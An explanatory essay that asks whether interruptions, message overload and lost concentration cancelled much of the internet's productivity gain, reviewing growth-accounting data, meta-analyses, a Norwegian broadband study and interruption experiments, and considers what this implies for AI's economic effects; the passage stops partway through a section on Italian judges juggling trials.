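# Whether distraction and friction offset the internet's productivity gains, and what that suggests for AI

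## The argument and the terms needed to test it

Output per hour worked is the usual measure of how productive an economy is. In the United States, it rose quickly for about a decade from 1995, while businesses moved their operations onto computers and the internet. It grew more slowly after that, by about 1.5% a year through the 2010s according to Syverson (2026). Economists have several explanations for the slowdown. Another explanation, which comes mostly from outside economics, is that the internet is partly responsible because it made work faster but also interrupted people and gave them too many messages to deal with, which offset much of the gain. Some writers now expect artificial intelligence (AI) to have the same effect.

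The journalist Ezra Klein made this case in *Beyond the ‘Matrix’ Theory of the Mind* (2023), a New York Times column that describes the internet as two tools. He asks readers to imagine hearing in 1970 about a wondrous future tool that would let most of humanity reach and work with anyone else, search nearly everything ever written, and translate text instantly. He then describes a sinister tool that would wear down its users' concentration, show them whatever they found hardest to look away from, and leave them always feeling that they had a pile of messages to check. A person who had heard only about the wondrous tool would have predicted much faster growth than occurred, and Klein thinks the sinister one helps explain why growth has been slow.

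Klein's evidence comes partly from an interview with Gloria Mark, an information scientist who found that people switch screens far more often than they did in 2004, and partly from his own experience. He could find research and contact experts very quickly, yet he doubted that he wrote the column any faster than he would have in 1970. Neither observation measures lost output, and Klein doesn't estimate it. The timing is also a problem for his argument. He contrasts recent growth with the 1950s and 1960s, when it was about twice as fast, but as Frey (2026) points out in *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution*, American productivity growth slowed sharply in the 1970s, before the public had the internet. Online distraction cannot have caused that slowdown and can at most explain why the internet's own boost was small or short.

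Klein thinks early enthusiasm about AI repeats the old error of counting benefits and leaving out drawbacks. The first of his three worries is that AI will distract people more than it helps them focus. The language models of 2023 often invented facts, so he expected them to spread fastest where mistakes hardly matter, as in quizzes, personalised games and artificial companions. In medicine and other fields where mistakes do matter, people would have to check the output, which would be very expensive. He cites the technology site CNET, which published 77 AI-generated articles after human editing and then found errors in 41 of them.

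Klein also fears a flood of text, because a language model lets anyone produce a document of almost any length with little effort, and somebody then has to deal with it. He borrows an example from The Economist, in which opponents of a housing development use AI to write a 1,000-page complaint that officials must answer. The officials could then use AI to summarise it. Jonathan Frankle, then chief scientist at the AI company MosaicML, called that outcome the "boring apocalypse", in which one person uses AI to expand a few points into a long email, another uses AI to shorten it again, and nobody is better off.

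Klein's remaining worry is that AI could get in the way of thinking. He gets his ideas while reading long court documents and writing bad first drafts, so he would lose some of them if he relied on even a good machine summary. He names the opposite belief, that people can gain knowledge without this work, after the film *The Matrix*, whose characters download skills into their heads.

Progress in AI affects these worries differently. The worry about distraction relies on the 2023 models being unreliable, so better models weaken it. But the flood of text grows as text becomes easier to produce, and people are most tempted to skip the reading and drafting when AI does them well. Klein's concerns have since changed. According to Fondacaro (2026), *Would I Press the AI Button?*, Klein supposes in his column of October 18, 2026 that AI will make people richer than ever, and asks whether that would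 be worth the loss of control and understanding. Nine days earlier, in The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026), he interviewed the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan. Narayanan holds that AI is close enough to past technologies for their history to be a guide, and the argument from the internet to AI needs something like that premise.

### Nixon's two channels and Thompson's wasted time

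Six years before Klein's column, the economist Dan Nixon put a similar idea into a more testable form in *Is the economy suffering from the crisis of attention?* (2017), a post on Bank Underground, a blog for Bank of England staff. He separated two channels through which distraction might lower productivity. First, workers lose effective working time to social media or shopping, to getting back into a task, and to the poorer work they do in between. Second, they lose some of their capacity to concentrate, and the loss lasts. Nixon reasons that this happens through habit. People whom notifications often interrupt begin to interrupt themselves, and people who monitor several message channels give none of their tasks full attention. An employer who silenced notifications would recover the lost minutes at once, but a weakened capacity to concentrate might recover slowly and would also affect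 workers at home and in their next jobs.

Nixon said he was offering a framework, not an answer. He found little research linking attention at work to the productivity of a whole economy, and he noted that digital technology probably raises productivity in other ways, such as by making information quicker to find. Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University who writes about concentration, responded to the post within a week and guessed that the lasting channel causes most of the harm. He thought companies had spent heavily on getting information to employees but neglected the conditions employees need to think about it. Newport's readers objected to one of Nixon's charts, which set rising smartphone shipments beside weak productivity growth. They pointed out that the 2008 financial crisis fell in the same years, and that two trends moving together do not show that one caused the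 other. They were right about the chart, and Newport himself wrote that progress would need more data.

Derek Thompson made a more modest claim in "AI Is a Waste of Time", an essay in The Atlantic from April 2023. In a passage quoted by the newsletter NextDraft in *We're All Wasted*, he writes that economists tend to picture what a new technology will add to output, but find it harder to model how it can both save and waste time. He had used the same laptop to write the essay and to put off writing it. Thompson does not say that the waste equals the saving, and he may not regard all of it as waste. According to a summary of a WBUR radio interview, *Most people use AI as a toy, even if it scares them* (2023), he called time-wasting uses a key piece of any technological development. If people learn what a tool is good for by playing with it, some of the lost time helps them use it productively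 later.

All three writers are concerned with focus and time. Klein's column barely mentions relationships, except to predict that AI friends and lovers will soon be common. The claim that the internet has displaced time with other people comes from a separate literature, but it often appears alongside complaints about productivity. For example, the introduction to *Breathe. We Can’t Keep Working Like This*, a New York Times podcast episode with Newport, moves from disappointing productivity figures to technologies that promised "socially rich lives" and left people empty. The two claims need separate tests, since a lonely person may produce as much per hour as anyone else.

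### What productivity figures measure

Labour productivity is output divided by hours worked. The Bureau of Labor Statistics illustrates this with trench-digging companies in *What's the difference between Labor Productivity and Total Factor Productivity?*. Alice's ten workers dig a mile a day by hand. Bob's two workers dig as much in a day with an excavator, so his labour productivity is five times hers.

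Total factor productivity (TFP) compares output with all the inputs together, machines included. Bob's excavator costs as much as eight workers, and once the bureau counts it, Alice and Bob are equally productive. Carlos has two workers and the same excavator but digs a mile and a half. His TFP is half as high again as Bob's, perhaps because he schedules better or has more skilful operators. TFP growth is what remains of output growth after the growth of labour and capital has been accounted for, whatever its cause. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Office of Productivity and Technology* handbook, the two measures are related in this way:

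growth in output per hour ≈ TFP growth + (capital's share of costs × growth in capital per hour) + (labour's share of costs × growth in labour composition)

Labour composition stands for the skills and experience of the workforce, which the bureau estimates from workers' age, sex, education and class of employment. Hours worked include paid coffee breaks and machine downtime, so a worker who watches videos for twenty paid minutes lowers labour productivity by reducing output without reducing hours. Watching them at home in the evening doesn't directly change output or hours. Labour composition doesn't measure how well people concentrate. If graduates today concentrated less well than graduates did in 1995, the bureau would still count an hour of their work as the same input, and the loss would appear as lower TFP. Klein describes productivity as how much more people can make with the same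 workers, factories and land, which is closer to TFP than to output per hour.

A gross gain is what a technology saves or adds before subtracting the losses it causes, and a net gain is what remains afterwards. If email saves an office worker sixty minutes a day but takes forty-five minutes to sort and answer, the gross gain is sixty minutes and the net gain is fifteen. National statistics contain only net gains, which makes them hard to interpret. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) finds that AI's effect on aggregate productivity growth appears small so far. Large savings offset by equally large new losses would produce that result, but so would small savings, and the paper also reports that most firms use AI lightly or not at all.

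An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on someone other than the person who decides. *What Are Externalities?* (Helbling, 2010) gives the standard case of a polluting factory, whose owner does not pay for the harm to the neighbours and therefore produces too much. An email that takes one minute to write and reaches thirty colleagues, each of whom spends a minute on it, has the same structure. One reader objected to Nixon that if distraction did so much harm, organisations would have noticed the missed deadlines and acted. Externalities offer a partial answer, because people have little reason to stop causing harm that others bear. But a company pays for both its senders' and its readers' time, so it has good reason to curb wasteful messages among its own staff. The answer works better for messages between organisations.

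A lower level of output differs from slower growth. If output per hour would otherwise grow by 2% a year, but over ten years distraction comes to take away 3% of what workers would have produced, growth averages about 1.7% a year over that decade. If distraction then gets no worse, growth returns to 2% in the eleventh year, while output stays 3% below where it would have been. A constant amount of distraction therefore cannot keep growth slow for decades, however large it is. For that to happen, the losses would have to keep rising, or distraction would have to damage the research and invention that later growth depends on.

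Gains behave in the same way. Arnon (2025), in *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, estimates that AI will make American output 1.5% higher by 2035 and 3.7% higher by 2075, but will permanently add less than 0.04 percentage points to annual growth. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, are more hopeful because they see suggestive evidence that generative AI keeps improving and prompts further inventions, and that it makes research cheaper. Either would let it raise growth for longer than many innovations, which do so only until most users have adopted them. By the same logic, a distraction that made scientists worse at research would hurt growth for longer than one that wasted the same number of hours in a billing department.

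### Three meanings of "offset"

People who say that distraction and friction offset the internet's productivity gains may mean any of three things. Suppose a technology would raise output per hour by 10% if it had no side effects.

People who say that distraction and friction offset the internet's productivity gains may mean that the costs cancelled the gain completely, so that output per hour ended up no higher than before. Klein, in The New York Times, says this of email and of Slack, a workplace chat program. He thinks their gains are real but "more than matched" by the burden of extra communication. They may mean only that the costs reduced the gain, say from 10% to 6%. Thompson's remark about his laptop implies only this. Nearly every technology has costs that reduce its gain, so the size of the reduction is what matters. Or they may mean that people missed a further gain, for example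 if the technology delivered its full 10% but would have delivered 15% with better habits and better-designed software. Klein makes this claim too. He thinks the internet's greatest promise was to make people "smarter and more capable as a collective", and that they have not got this benefit.

He moves between these meanings without saying so, and they need different evidence. The rise in productivity growth between 1995 and 2005, which Klein accepts, counts against the claim that costs completely cancelled the gains in those years, though costs may have grown later as people began to use the internet on their phones. To show that costs reduced the gains, researchers have to measure particular costs and compare them with the gross gain. National statistics can't show a gain that never happened, so the best evidence for a missed gain would come from comparing people or firms that use the same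 technology differently. Nixon suggested comparing firms that try to protect their employees' attention with other firms in the same industry.

### The mechanisms

Five mechanisms could produce such costs, and they would reach output per hour by different routes.

- Interruptions take minutes out of paid hours and may lower the quality of the work around them. This is the core of Nixon's channel of lost working time.
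- Message volume costs the recipients time. It is the clearest externality of the five, and the one that cheap machine-written text would most directly enlarge.
- Entertainment lowers measured productivity when people turn to it in paid hours. In the evening it can do so only indirectly, for example by leaving them tired the next day. Yglesias (2026), in *The real reason nobody feels good about technological progress*, calls the internet a small miracle that people mostly use to watch short videos, which is a complaint about life as much as about output.
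- Lost learning covers both Nixon's lasting channel and Klein's worry about delegated reading and drafting. It would build up slowly and appear as weaker TFP growth, possibly years after the habits that caused it.
- Lost human contact is mainly a loss of well-being, which productivity statistics leave out. It would lower output only if isolated people worked less well, or if colleagues who seldom met learned less from one another.

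## What computers and the internet added to output per hour

Whether such costs cancelled much of the internet's benefit depends on how large the benefit was. Economists were arguing about what computers had added to output before most people had heard of the internet. In July 1987 Robert Solow, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote in the New York Times Book Review that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." His article, *We'd Better Watch Out*, reviewed a book on American manufacturing by Stephen Cohen and John Zysman, who believed that programmable automation had revolutionised manufacturing and that American industry had failed to take advantage of it. They also said they did not need to show a break in the trend of productivity growth. Solow thought this was a sign of embarrassment, which everyone else shared, because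 productivity growth had slowed everywhere, including Japan, during what felt like a technological revolution.

Economists came to call this the productivity paradox. Erik Brynjolfsson reviewed the research on it in *The Productivity Paradox of Information Technology* (1993), and much of that research was discouraging. Loveman studied 60 business units and found that information technology (IT) had added roughly nothing to their output. Morrison and Berndt estimated that an extra dollar American manufacturers spent on IT returned about 80 cents. Weill found gains from systems that process transactions but could not identify any from investments such as email.

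Brynjolfsson considered four explanations for the paradox. The statistics might miss the benefits, since a bank can appear less productive when its cash machines lead customers to write fewer cheques. Firms might need years to learn how to use computers, as factories had needed about twenty years to gain much from electricity. IT might help a firm take business from its rivals without adding to total output. Finally, managers might be using IT badly, and here he described something close to the friction costs that worry Klein. In 1960 it made sense for a manager to gather all the available information before deciding, but a manager who did so with a computer could be overwhelmed, and faster machines could create a bottleneck at every person who had to handle their output. Brynjolfsson considered such misuse possible but thought measurement errors probably explained most of the paradox.

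He also doubted that computers could yet have had a visible effect on the whole economy. The country's stock of IT was worth about 10% of its annual output. If it earned a return of 20%, it would have raised output by 2%. Spread over the roughly thirty years the stock had taken to accumulate, that is less than 0.1 percentage points of growth a year, too little to distinguish from everything else that affects an economy.

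### One fast decade between two slow periods

Solow wrote in the middle of a long slow period. Syverson's slides, *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the U.S. Productivity Slowdown*, show that American output per hour grew by 2.7% a year from 1947 to 1973, 1.6% from 1974 to 1994, 2.8% from 1995 to 2004, and 1.3% from 2005 to 2015. Other economists' figures differ slightly. *Productivity Growth in the 2000s* (DeLong 2003) gives 2.8% for 1947 to 1973. Syverson's more recent estimate for the 2010s, which runs to 2019, is about 1.5% a year, still far below the pace of 1995 to 2004. Output per hour doubles in about 25 years if it grows by 2.8% a year, but takes about 54 years at 1.3%.

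The fast decade began about when businesses went online, which suggests that the internet helped. The dates alone cannot show how much, because many other things changed in 1995 and again in 2005. Economists usually try to separate the effects of these changes with a method called growth accounting.

### How growth accounting works

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' formula given earlier uses growth accounting to divide growth in output per hour among capital, labour composition and TFP. Economists using this method start with total output and weight the growth of each input, including hours, by that input's share of the economy's income.

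To get from output to output per hour, the economist subtracts the growth in hours from both sides. Since the income shares add up to one, this removes hours as a separate item and turns the growth of each kind of capital into growth of capital per hour. To isolate IT, the economist then splits the formula's capital term in two:

contribution of capital = (IT's income share × growth in IT capital per hour) + (other capital's income share × growth in other capital per hour)

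Economists call this contribution capital deepening. Suppose that IT capital earns 5% of all income and grows by 13% in a year when hours grow by 1%. IT capital per hour then grows by about 12% and contributes 0.05 × 12, or 0.6 percentage points, to growth in output per hour. If output per hour grows by 2% that year, other capital, labour composition and TFP account for the remaining 1.4 points.

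Using income shares as weights assumes that markets are competitive and that companies keep buying computers until the next one would only just pay for itself. Under those conditions, IT's income share also measures how much output responds to IT. With a 5% share, 1% more IT capital raises output by 0.05%.

Nobody records how much income a company's computers earn, so economists estimate it from what computers cost to own. In *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s*, Oliner and Sichel (2000) assume that every kind of capital earns the same return after costs, which they put at about 4% for 1997. A personal computer lost about 30% of its value that year through depreciation and another 34% because computer prices were falling. It therefore had to earn about 68% of its value in a year to be worth owning, or $680 for a $1,000 computer.

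Growth accounting assumes that companies were right to buy their computers. If those computers also distracted staff and managers failed to notice, the calculation would still attribute nearly the full 0.6 points to IT capital, and the lost output would appear as lower TFP. The contribution of IT capital is therefore closer to a gross gain than a net one. Oliner and Sichel themselves call the method's explanation of growth superficial, because it counts the equipment businesses accumulated without explaining the inventions that made them want it.

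### IT's contribution before and after 2004

*Is the Information Technology Revolution Over?* (Byrne, Oliner and Sichel, 2013) applies this method to American businesses outside farming from 1974 to 2012. It counts IT's contribution as the growing use of computer hardware, software and communication equipment throughout the economy, plus TFP growth in the industries that make these products and the semiconductors inside them. The middle rows of the table add up to the first, apart from rounding, and the last row combines the two IT rows.

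| Percentage points a year | 1974–95 | 1995–2004 | 2004–12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in output per hour | 1.56 | 3.06 | 1.56 |
| Use of IT capital | 0.41 | 0.78 | 0.36 |
| Use of other capital | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| Labour composition | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.34 |
| TFP in industries that make IT | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| TFP in all other industries | 0.13 | 0.90 | 0.06 |
| Adjustments for the business cycle and for installing new capital | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.14 |
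| Total contribution of IT | 0.77 | 1.50 | 0.64 |

IT accounted for about half of all growth in output per hour up to 2004 and about two-fifths afterwards. It also accounted for roughly half of the acceleration in 1995 and slightly more than half of the slowdown in 2004. After 2004, its contribution to growth fell by more than half, to a little less than it had been before 1995.

Distraction is not an obvious reason for that fall. Businesses added IT capital more slowly after 2004, and the industries that make IT improved more slowly. Those industries also became a smaller part of the American economy as companies moved production abroad, which had little to do with distraction in American offices. Between 2000 and 2012, the share of business output that came from making computers, communication equipment and semiconductors fell by more than 70%.

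Large effects from distraction and friction would mostly lower TFP in all the other industries, where growth fell from 0.90 points a year to 0.06. That fall is large enough to include a substantial offset, but it could equally reflect other causes, such as the aftermath of the financial crisis or a shortage of new ideas. TFP in these industries had grown almost as slowly between 1974 and 1995, at 0.13 points a year, when hardly anyone had the internet. The decade of fast growth was the unusual period, and an explanation that attributes its end to distraction has to account for the similarly slow growth before it.

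Oliner and Sichel used the same method to answer Solow. They had argued in 1994 that there was no paradox, because computers were still too small a fraction of the capital stock to justify people's expectations. *The Solow Productivity Paradox* (Triplett 1999) lists this first among the common explanations. Oliner and Sichel estimated that computer hardware contributed about a quarter of a percentage point a year to output growth of around 3% from 1974 to 1990. That is several times Brynjolfsson's rough figure, partly because computers lose value so fast that they have to earn far more than 20% a year. It would still have been easy to overlook in 1987. By the late 1990s businesses owned far more computers, and Oliner and Sichel estimated that using IT and producing computers together explained about two-thirds of the rise in productivity growth between the first and second halves of the decade.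 Solow was right about the statistics of his time, but hidden costs are not needed to explain them.

IT does not explain all of the productivity growth from 1995 to 2004. Businesses cut their IT investment sharply after the technology crash of 2000, and many analysts expected productivity growth to fall, but it rose for several more years. Oliner, Sichel and Stiroh (2007), in *Explaining a Productive Decade*, found that IT capital was linked to changes in productivity growth across industries in the 1990s, but not after 2000. The industries whose profits had fallen most by 2001 tended to make the largest productivity gains in the following years, which suggests that some of the growth came from one-time gains from cutting costs. The whole surge is therefore too high a baseline for judging how much of the internet's promised growth was later lost.

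### Separating the internet from other technology

Growth accounting has no separate entry for the internet. A company's network cables count as communication equipment and its web server as hardware, while the time an employee saves by using a free search engine can appear only in TFP. Researchers studying the internet itself have mostly tested whether countries with more internet access grew faster.

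*Does ICT Generate Economic Growth?* (Stanley, Doucouliagos and Steel, 2018) combined 466 estimates from 59 studies of information and communication technology (ICT). It found that computing, mobile phones and landlines had all contributed to growth in developed countries, but found little evidence that the internet had.

An earlier draft, Stanley, Doucouliagos and Steel (2015), uses a slightly smaller set of 415 estimates and describes the method in detail. Because the studies measured technology in different units, the draft converts every result into a partial correlation, a number between −1 and 1 that expresses how closely a technology and economic growth move together after allowing for the other variables in the study. It then corrects for publication bias, the tendency of researchers and journals to prefer positive, statistically significant results. A small study can get such a result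 only if its estimate happens to be large, so if the least precise studies report the biggest effects, some weaker results probably went unpublished. The correction estimates what a perfectly precise study would have found.

For developed countries, the draft gives a correlation of 0.36 for computing, 0.19 for mobile phones and 0.07 for landlines, with no notable effect for the internet. Bias towards positive results was especially clear among the internet studies, so correcting for it made the literature look less favourable.

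The internet result depends on the statistical method used. When Stanley and his co-authors analyzed the 112 internet estimates separately and allowed for more differences between the studies, two methods showed that internet access raised growth, but a method that gives less weight to unusual results did not confirm it. The strong result for computing comes from 48 estimates in only six studies.

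This null result gives some reason to doubt that internet access produced a large and lasting difference in growth between countries with more of it and those with less, but it can't show that the internet added nothing. Rich countries went online at about the same time, and a gain they all shared would not make any of them grow faster than the others. A one-time rise of a few per cent in the level of output, spread over a decade, would also be hard to detect among the other reasons countries grow at different rates. And computers became more useful once they were connected, so some of the benefit of connection may appear in these studies as a benefit of computing.

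Across all technologies, the draft's correlation was about 0.2, which means that ICT explained about 4% of the variation in growth that other factors had left unexplained. That is different from causing 4% of growth. A technology that raised growth by the same amount in every country would explain none of the variation, however large that amount was. In their conclusions, the researchers nevertheless illustrate ICT's importance by removing 4% from America's growth rate.

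The null result, like national statistics, is consistent with either a small gain or a large one that distraction cancelled. Two of the three researchers wrote in The Conversation that the internet makes it easier to procrastinate at work, which may harm performance. They also suggested that its benefits might take longer to arrive. Their meta-analysis measured neither distraction nor the size of any gain before distraction. It also left out growth accounting, which doesn't produce the margins of error their method needs, so it doesn't contradict the estimates of Byrne and his colleagues. Because their original search for studies ended in February 2014, the draft offers little evidence about the years when most people had smartphones.

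### Norwegian firms with and without broadband

Comparing firms within one country removes many of these difficulties but introduces another. Well-run firms tend to adopt new technology early, so they may be more productive than other firms for reasons unrelated to the technology. In a 2007 review, Draca, Sadun and Van Reenen concluded that nobody had yet produced convincing evidence that ICT caused productivity to rise.

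Akerman, Gaarder and Mogstad (2015), in *The Skill Complementarity of Broadband Internet*, found a way around this problem in Norway. The Norwegian government wanted broadband available everywhere at a uniform price, but it had limited money, and mountains and fjords made some areas slow and expensive to connect. Broadband therefore reached the country's 428 municipalities at different times between 2001 and 2007. The researchers compared changes in firms' output as broadband spread through their municipality with changes over the same years in places where it spread faster or slower. This comparison removes the effects of permanent differences between municipalities and of changes that affected the whole country at once.

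The comparison is evidence of cause only if broadband did not arrive first where productivity was about to rise anyway. The researchers found that its timing was unrelated to a municipality's earlier industries, output, skills or wage growth. It was related to how urban the municipality was, but only until 2002. Their results changed little when they left out Oslo and the other large cities, or allowed each municipality to follow its own trend.

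The researchers estimated that when broadband became available to another 10% of a municipality's households, local firms produced about 0.4% more from the same inputs. They used household coverage because they had no direct data on which firms could get a connection. If the effect was the same at every level of coverage, going from no coverage to full coverage would have raised output by about 4%. This would be a one-time increase and would not make output grow faster afterward.

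Akerman and his co-authors advise caution about the 0.4%, and the small rise in broadband adoption is another reason for it. The same 10-point increase in coverage led only about 2.3% of firms to adopt broadband. If those firms produced the whole gain, their output must have risen by about 17% on average, which seems a lot for a faster connection. Some of the gain may have come from firms that already had broadband, or from something else that came with the wider coverage.

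The gains were uneven. A 10-point increase in coverage raised the hourly wages of workers with a college degree by about 0.2%, while wages fell by about 0.1% for workers who had not finished high school. Output came to depend more on graduates and less on the least educated workers. The researchers' explanation is that broadband helps people who solve problems and handle complex information, but replaces people who do routine tasks. Graduates were more likely to work at a computer and so had more chances to waste time online, yet they were the workers who became more productive. This is evidence against the idea that distraction cancelled the internet's gains in those years.

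Other studies have found weaker or less consistent effects. Stanley and his co-authors cite Polák's meta-analysis of 68 studies of ICT, which found an extremely weak effect on firms. Akerman and colleagues mention that Forman, Goldfarb and Greenstein found a link between internet investment and growth in wages and jobs in some American counties but not in others. These studies lack a staged roll-out like Norway's to help separate cause from coincidence, but they suggest that Norway's experience may not be typical.

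### Costs inside and outside the firm

The Norwegian estimate already includes distraction inside the firm. Employees could use the same connection to find a supplier more quickly, read the news or plan a holiday, and the firm's accounts record only what they produced. The 0.4% is therefore a net gain. If employees had wasted as much time as they saved, there would have been no gain. The estimate suggests that distraction did not cancel the whole gain inside these firms, but it could still have removed a sizeable part, since the researchers could not say how large the gross gain was.

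It also leaves out time lost at other firms. When a company gets broadband and sends more messages, some of the people who have to read them work elsewhere. If they work in a municipality still waiting for broadband, the time they lose lowers measured productivity there, which makes broadband look better than it is. If the extra messages reach every firm in Norway equally, the comparison removes their effect, as it does with any nationwide change.

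Brynjolfsson's point about rivalry also applies here. A firm with broadband might win customers from one without it, raising its own output but not the country's. The researchers repeated their analysis of wages and productivity using 46 larger regions instead of municipalities and got similar results. This makes it less likely that firms were only taking business from their neighbours, but it doesn't rule out competition between regions. National statistics cancel out such transfers and include the time one firm loses to another's messages, but they can't show whether the internet caused either effect.

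Akerman and colleagues measured labour by what firms paid their workers, not by hours worked, so some losses would even appear as productivity gains. For example, an employee on a fixed salary who answers email every evening would seem more productive, although the extra output was produced in their free time.

The study also measured the effect of faster internet, not of having internet at all. It counted any connection faster than 256 kilobits a second as broadband, and firms with a telephone line could already use slower dial-up. Any distraction that came with dial-up was therefore there before the comparison began. The data end in 2007, the year Apple released the first iPhone, so they could not show a loss of concentration that built up over a decade of smartphone use.

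## Interruptions and switching between tasks

The Norwegian study could not show how much output employees lost to interruptions. Psychologists and computer scientists have tried to measure the loss directly by following people at work or interrupting them in a laboratory. Economists have studied the related habit of keeping many pieces of work open at once.

### The stages of one interruption

*EEG Correlates of Cognitive Dynamics in Task Resumption After Interruptions* defines an interruption as a task that draws a person's attention away from a main task before they have finished it, when they intend to return. Suppose an accountant is checking invoices when a message appears. Noticing it takes a moment of attention even if she ignores it. If she opens it, she has to stop checking invoices and work out what the sender wants. She then spends time answering it and perhaps reading two others.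 When she returns to the invoices, she has to find her place and remember what she was about to do, and she may still be thinking about the message for a while.

The organisational psychologist Sophie Leroy named these leftover thoughts "attention residue" in a 2009 paper. In her experiments, people worked on a word puzzle and then switched to judging job applicants' résumés. Those who had to leave the puzzle unfinished found it harder to turn their attention to the résumés and did worse on them. People switched best when they had finished the puzzle under time pressure, which seems to have helped them stop thinking about it; finishing alone was not enough. Residue can therefore also harm the interrupting task, for example if the accountant answers her message carelessly because she is still thinking about the invoices.

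Other experiments measure how quickly people resume a task after an interruption. In *Resuming a Dynamic Task Following Increasingly Long Interruptions*, people tracked certain moving dots among others that looked the same. The longer the interruption, the more slowly they resumed and the fewer dots they identified. After a 30-second interruption, they identified an average of 2.53 dots correctly, compared with 2.08 expected from guessing. An accountant returning to an invoice should lose less, because the invoice doesn't change while she is away. But performance also suffered after interruptions in all three experiments in *Examining the cognitive processes underlying resumption costs in task-interruption contexts*, where the main task was a fixed sequence of steps.

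A simple sum turns these stages into lost time:

time lost = number of interruptions × (time away + recovery time)

If the accountant has 12 interruptions a day, spends two minutes away each time and needs one minute to recover, she loses 36 minutes, or 7.5% of an eight-hour day. This overstates the loss if some of the messages are part of her job. If eight come from clients whose questions she has to answer, she loses only the recovery time on those, and her total loss falls to 20 minutes. The calculation also leaves out mistakes. The result depends heavily on recovery time. If she needed ten minutes to recover instead of one, the 12 interruptions would take up nearly two and a half hours.

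### How long people stay on one screen

The best-known measurements of switching come from Gloria Mark, whom Klein interviewed. In 2004 she and Victor González published a study of 14 analysts, software developers and managers at an investment firm. An observer followed each of them with a stopwatch and noted every change of activity. Mark says that in this early work people spent about two and a half minutes on a screen before switching. By 2012 she was using software that recorded each change of window, and the average was 75 seconds. In studies by Mark and others from about 2016 onwards, the average was about 47 seconds. One of these studies followed 40 office workers for 12 working days.

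People probably switch more often than they did in 2004, but these figures may exaggerate the change. The studies covered small groups in different workplaces, not the same people over time. The method also changed between the first two measurements, from a person with a stopwatch to software, which catches quick window changes that a person could miss. The fall from 75 to 47 seconds is easier to interpret because software recorded both figures.

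Shorter spells do not by themselves prove that people produce less. A lawyer who moves from a contract to a statute and back has changed screens twice without leaving her task. If a search that once took twenty minutes in a library now takes twenty seconds in a browser, the average spell gets shorter because the work has become faster. To account for this difficulty, González and Mark also grouped activities by project. They found that people stayed with one project for around twelve minutes, several times as long as with one document or tool. Mark's series doesn't measure output, so it can't show whether switching lowers it.

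### The 25-minute recovery and the 10-point fall in IQ

Claims that people need about 25 minutes to recover from each interruption, and that incoming messages lower a person's IQ by 10 points, make the harm from interruptions look enormous. A typical passage, in The Entrepreneurs Network's *Are digital distractions harming labour productivity?*, gives a recovery time of nearly half an hour and compares the effect of distraction to losing a night's sleep and to twice the effect of marijuana.

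The recovery time comes from *No Task Left Behind?* (2005), in which Mark, González and Justin Harris observed 24 information workers. When people returned to interrupted work on the same day, they did so after about 25 minutes on average, and they had usually worked on at least two other things in the meantime. The figure therefore measures how long the interruption lasted, most of which was spent on other work. It is weak evidence of how long people needed to concentrate again after they returned. It also cannot apply to every switch, because someone who changes screens every 47 seconds switches about 77 times an hour, and recovering for 25 minutes after each switch would take 32 hours.

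A later experiment by Mark suggests almost the opposite. In *The Cost of Interrupted Work* (2008), she, Daniela Gudith and Ulrich Klocke had 48 students answer emails in a simulated office job and interrupted some of them with calls and instant messages. Not counting time spent on the interruptions, the interrupted students finished the emails slightly sooner than the others, and their answers were no worse. They seem to have made up for the lost time by working faster and writing less, but they reported more stress, frustration and pressure. The task lasted only about twenty minutes, so the experiment cannot show whether people could keep this up all day.

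The 10-point fall in IQ comes from the psychologist Glenn Wilson, whom Hewlett-Packard hired in 2005 for a publicity campaign about "infomania". Wilson tested eight people in quiet conditions and again while phones rang and emails arrived. They scored about 10 points lower with the distractions. Wilson later complained that the press had misrepresented this small test. He said that the effect was temporary and that others had added the comparisons with marijuana and lost sleep against his advice. The test supports the claim that people do worse on a reasoning test while a phone is ringing. It did not measure how much distraction impairs people's thinking in an ordinary office, or whether it does lasting harm to concentration.

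### Experiments with email and notifications

*A Pace Not Dictated by Electrons* (Mark, Voida and Cardello, 2012) compared 13 information workers' normal days with five working days without email. Software recorded them changing windows about 37 times an hour with email and about 18 times without it. They also wore heart monitors, which recorded a physical sign of stress. According to UC Irvine, where Mark works, people with email were in a constant state of "high alert", while the heart rates of those without it varied more naturally.

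This is good evidence that email causes a large share of switching, though the group was tiny and there was no separate control group. The experiment did not measure what the workers produced, and it could not show what would happen if a whole organisation gave up email. According to Newport's *The Case Against Email Strengthens*, the participants worked at a government research facility, each on a different team. Their teammates still had email and could pass on anything important, perhaps at some cost to their own time.

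Limiting email is more practical than banning it. Kostadin Kushlev and Elizabeth Dunn (2015) asked 124 adults to check their email only three times a day for one week and as often as they liked for another, in random order. People reported less stress in the week of limited checking. Since each person did both, differences between calm and anxious people cannot explain the result. But participants knew which week was supposed to be restful, and the drop in reported stress doesn't show that they got more done.

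Nicholas Fitz, Kushlev and colleagues (2019) ran a similar test of notifications with 237 smartphone users in India. For two weeks an app delivered their notifications as usual, in hourly batches, in three batches a day, or not at all. People who received three batches a day said they felt more attentive, more productive and less stressed than those who received notifications as usual. Hourly batches helped much less. Turning notifications off brought few of the benefits and made people more anxious about missing something. Messages evidently distract people partly because they worry about what the messages might contain, and an employer cannot remove that worry just by switching off the alerts.

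These experiments give fairly consistent evidence that frequent messages cause stress and extra switching. None measured output, so they do not establish how much an employer would gain by restricting messages and cannot provide the recovery time needed for the calculation above.

### Keeping many cases or projects open

Better evidence on output comes from two kinds of work in which researchers can count finished cases or projects. In *The Inefficiency of Worker Time Use*, Coviello, Ichino and Persico (2015) studied judges in Italy, where a lottery assigns cases, so judges receive similar workloads and fast or ambitious judges cannot choose easier cases. Judges who worked on more trials at once took longer to complete their cases. The researchers allowed for permanent differences between judges and used the lottery's random variation to isolate the effect of juggling trials. They concluded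 that juggling substantially lowered the judges' productivity. It did not seem to make their decisions worse, since parties appealed about the same share of them.

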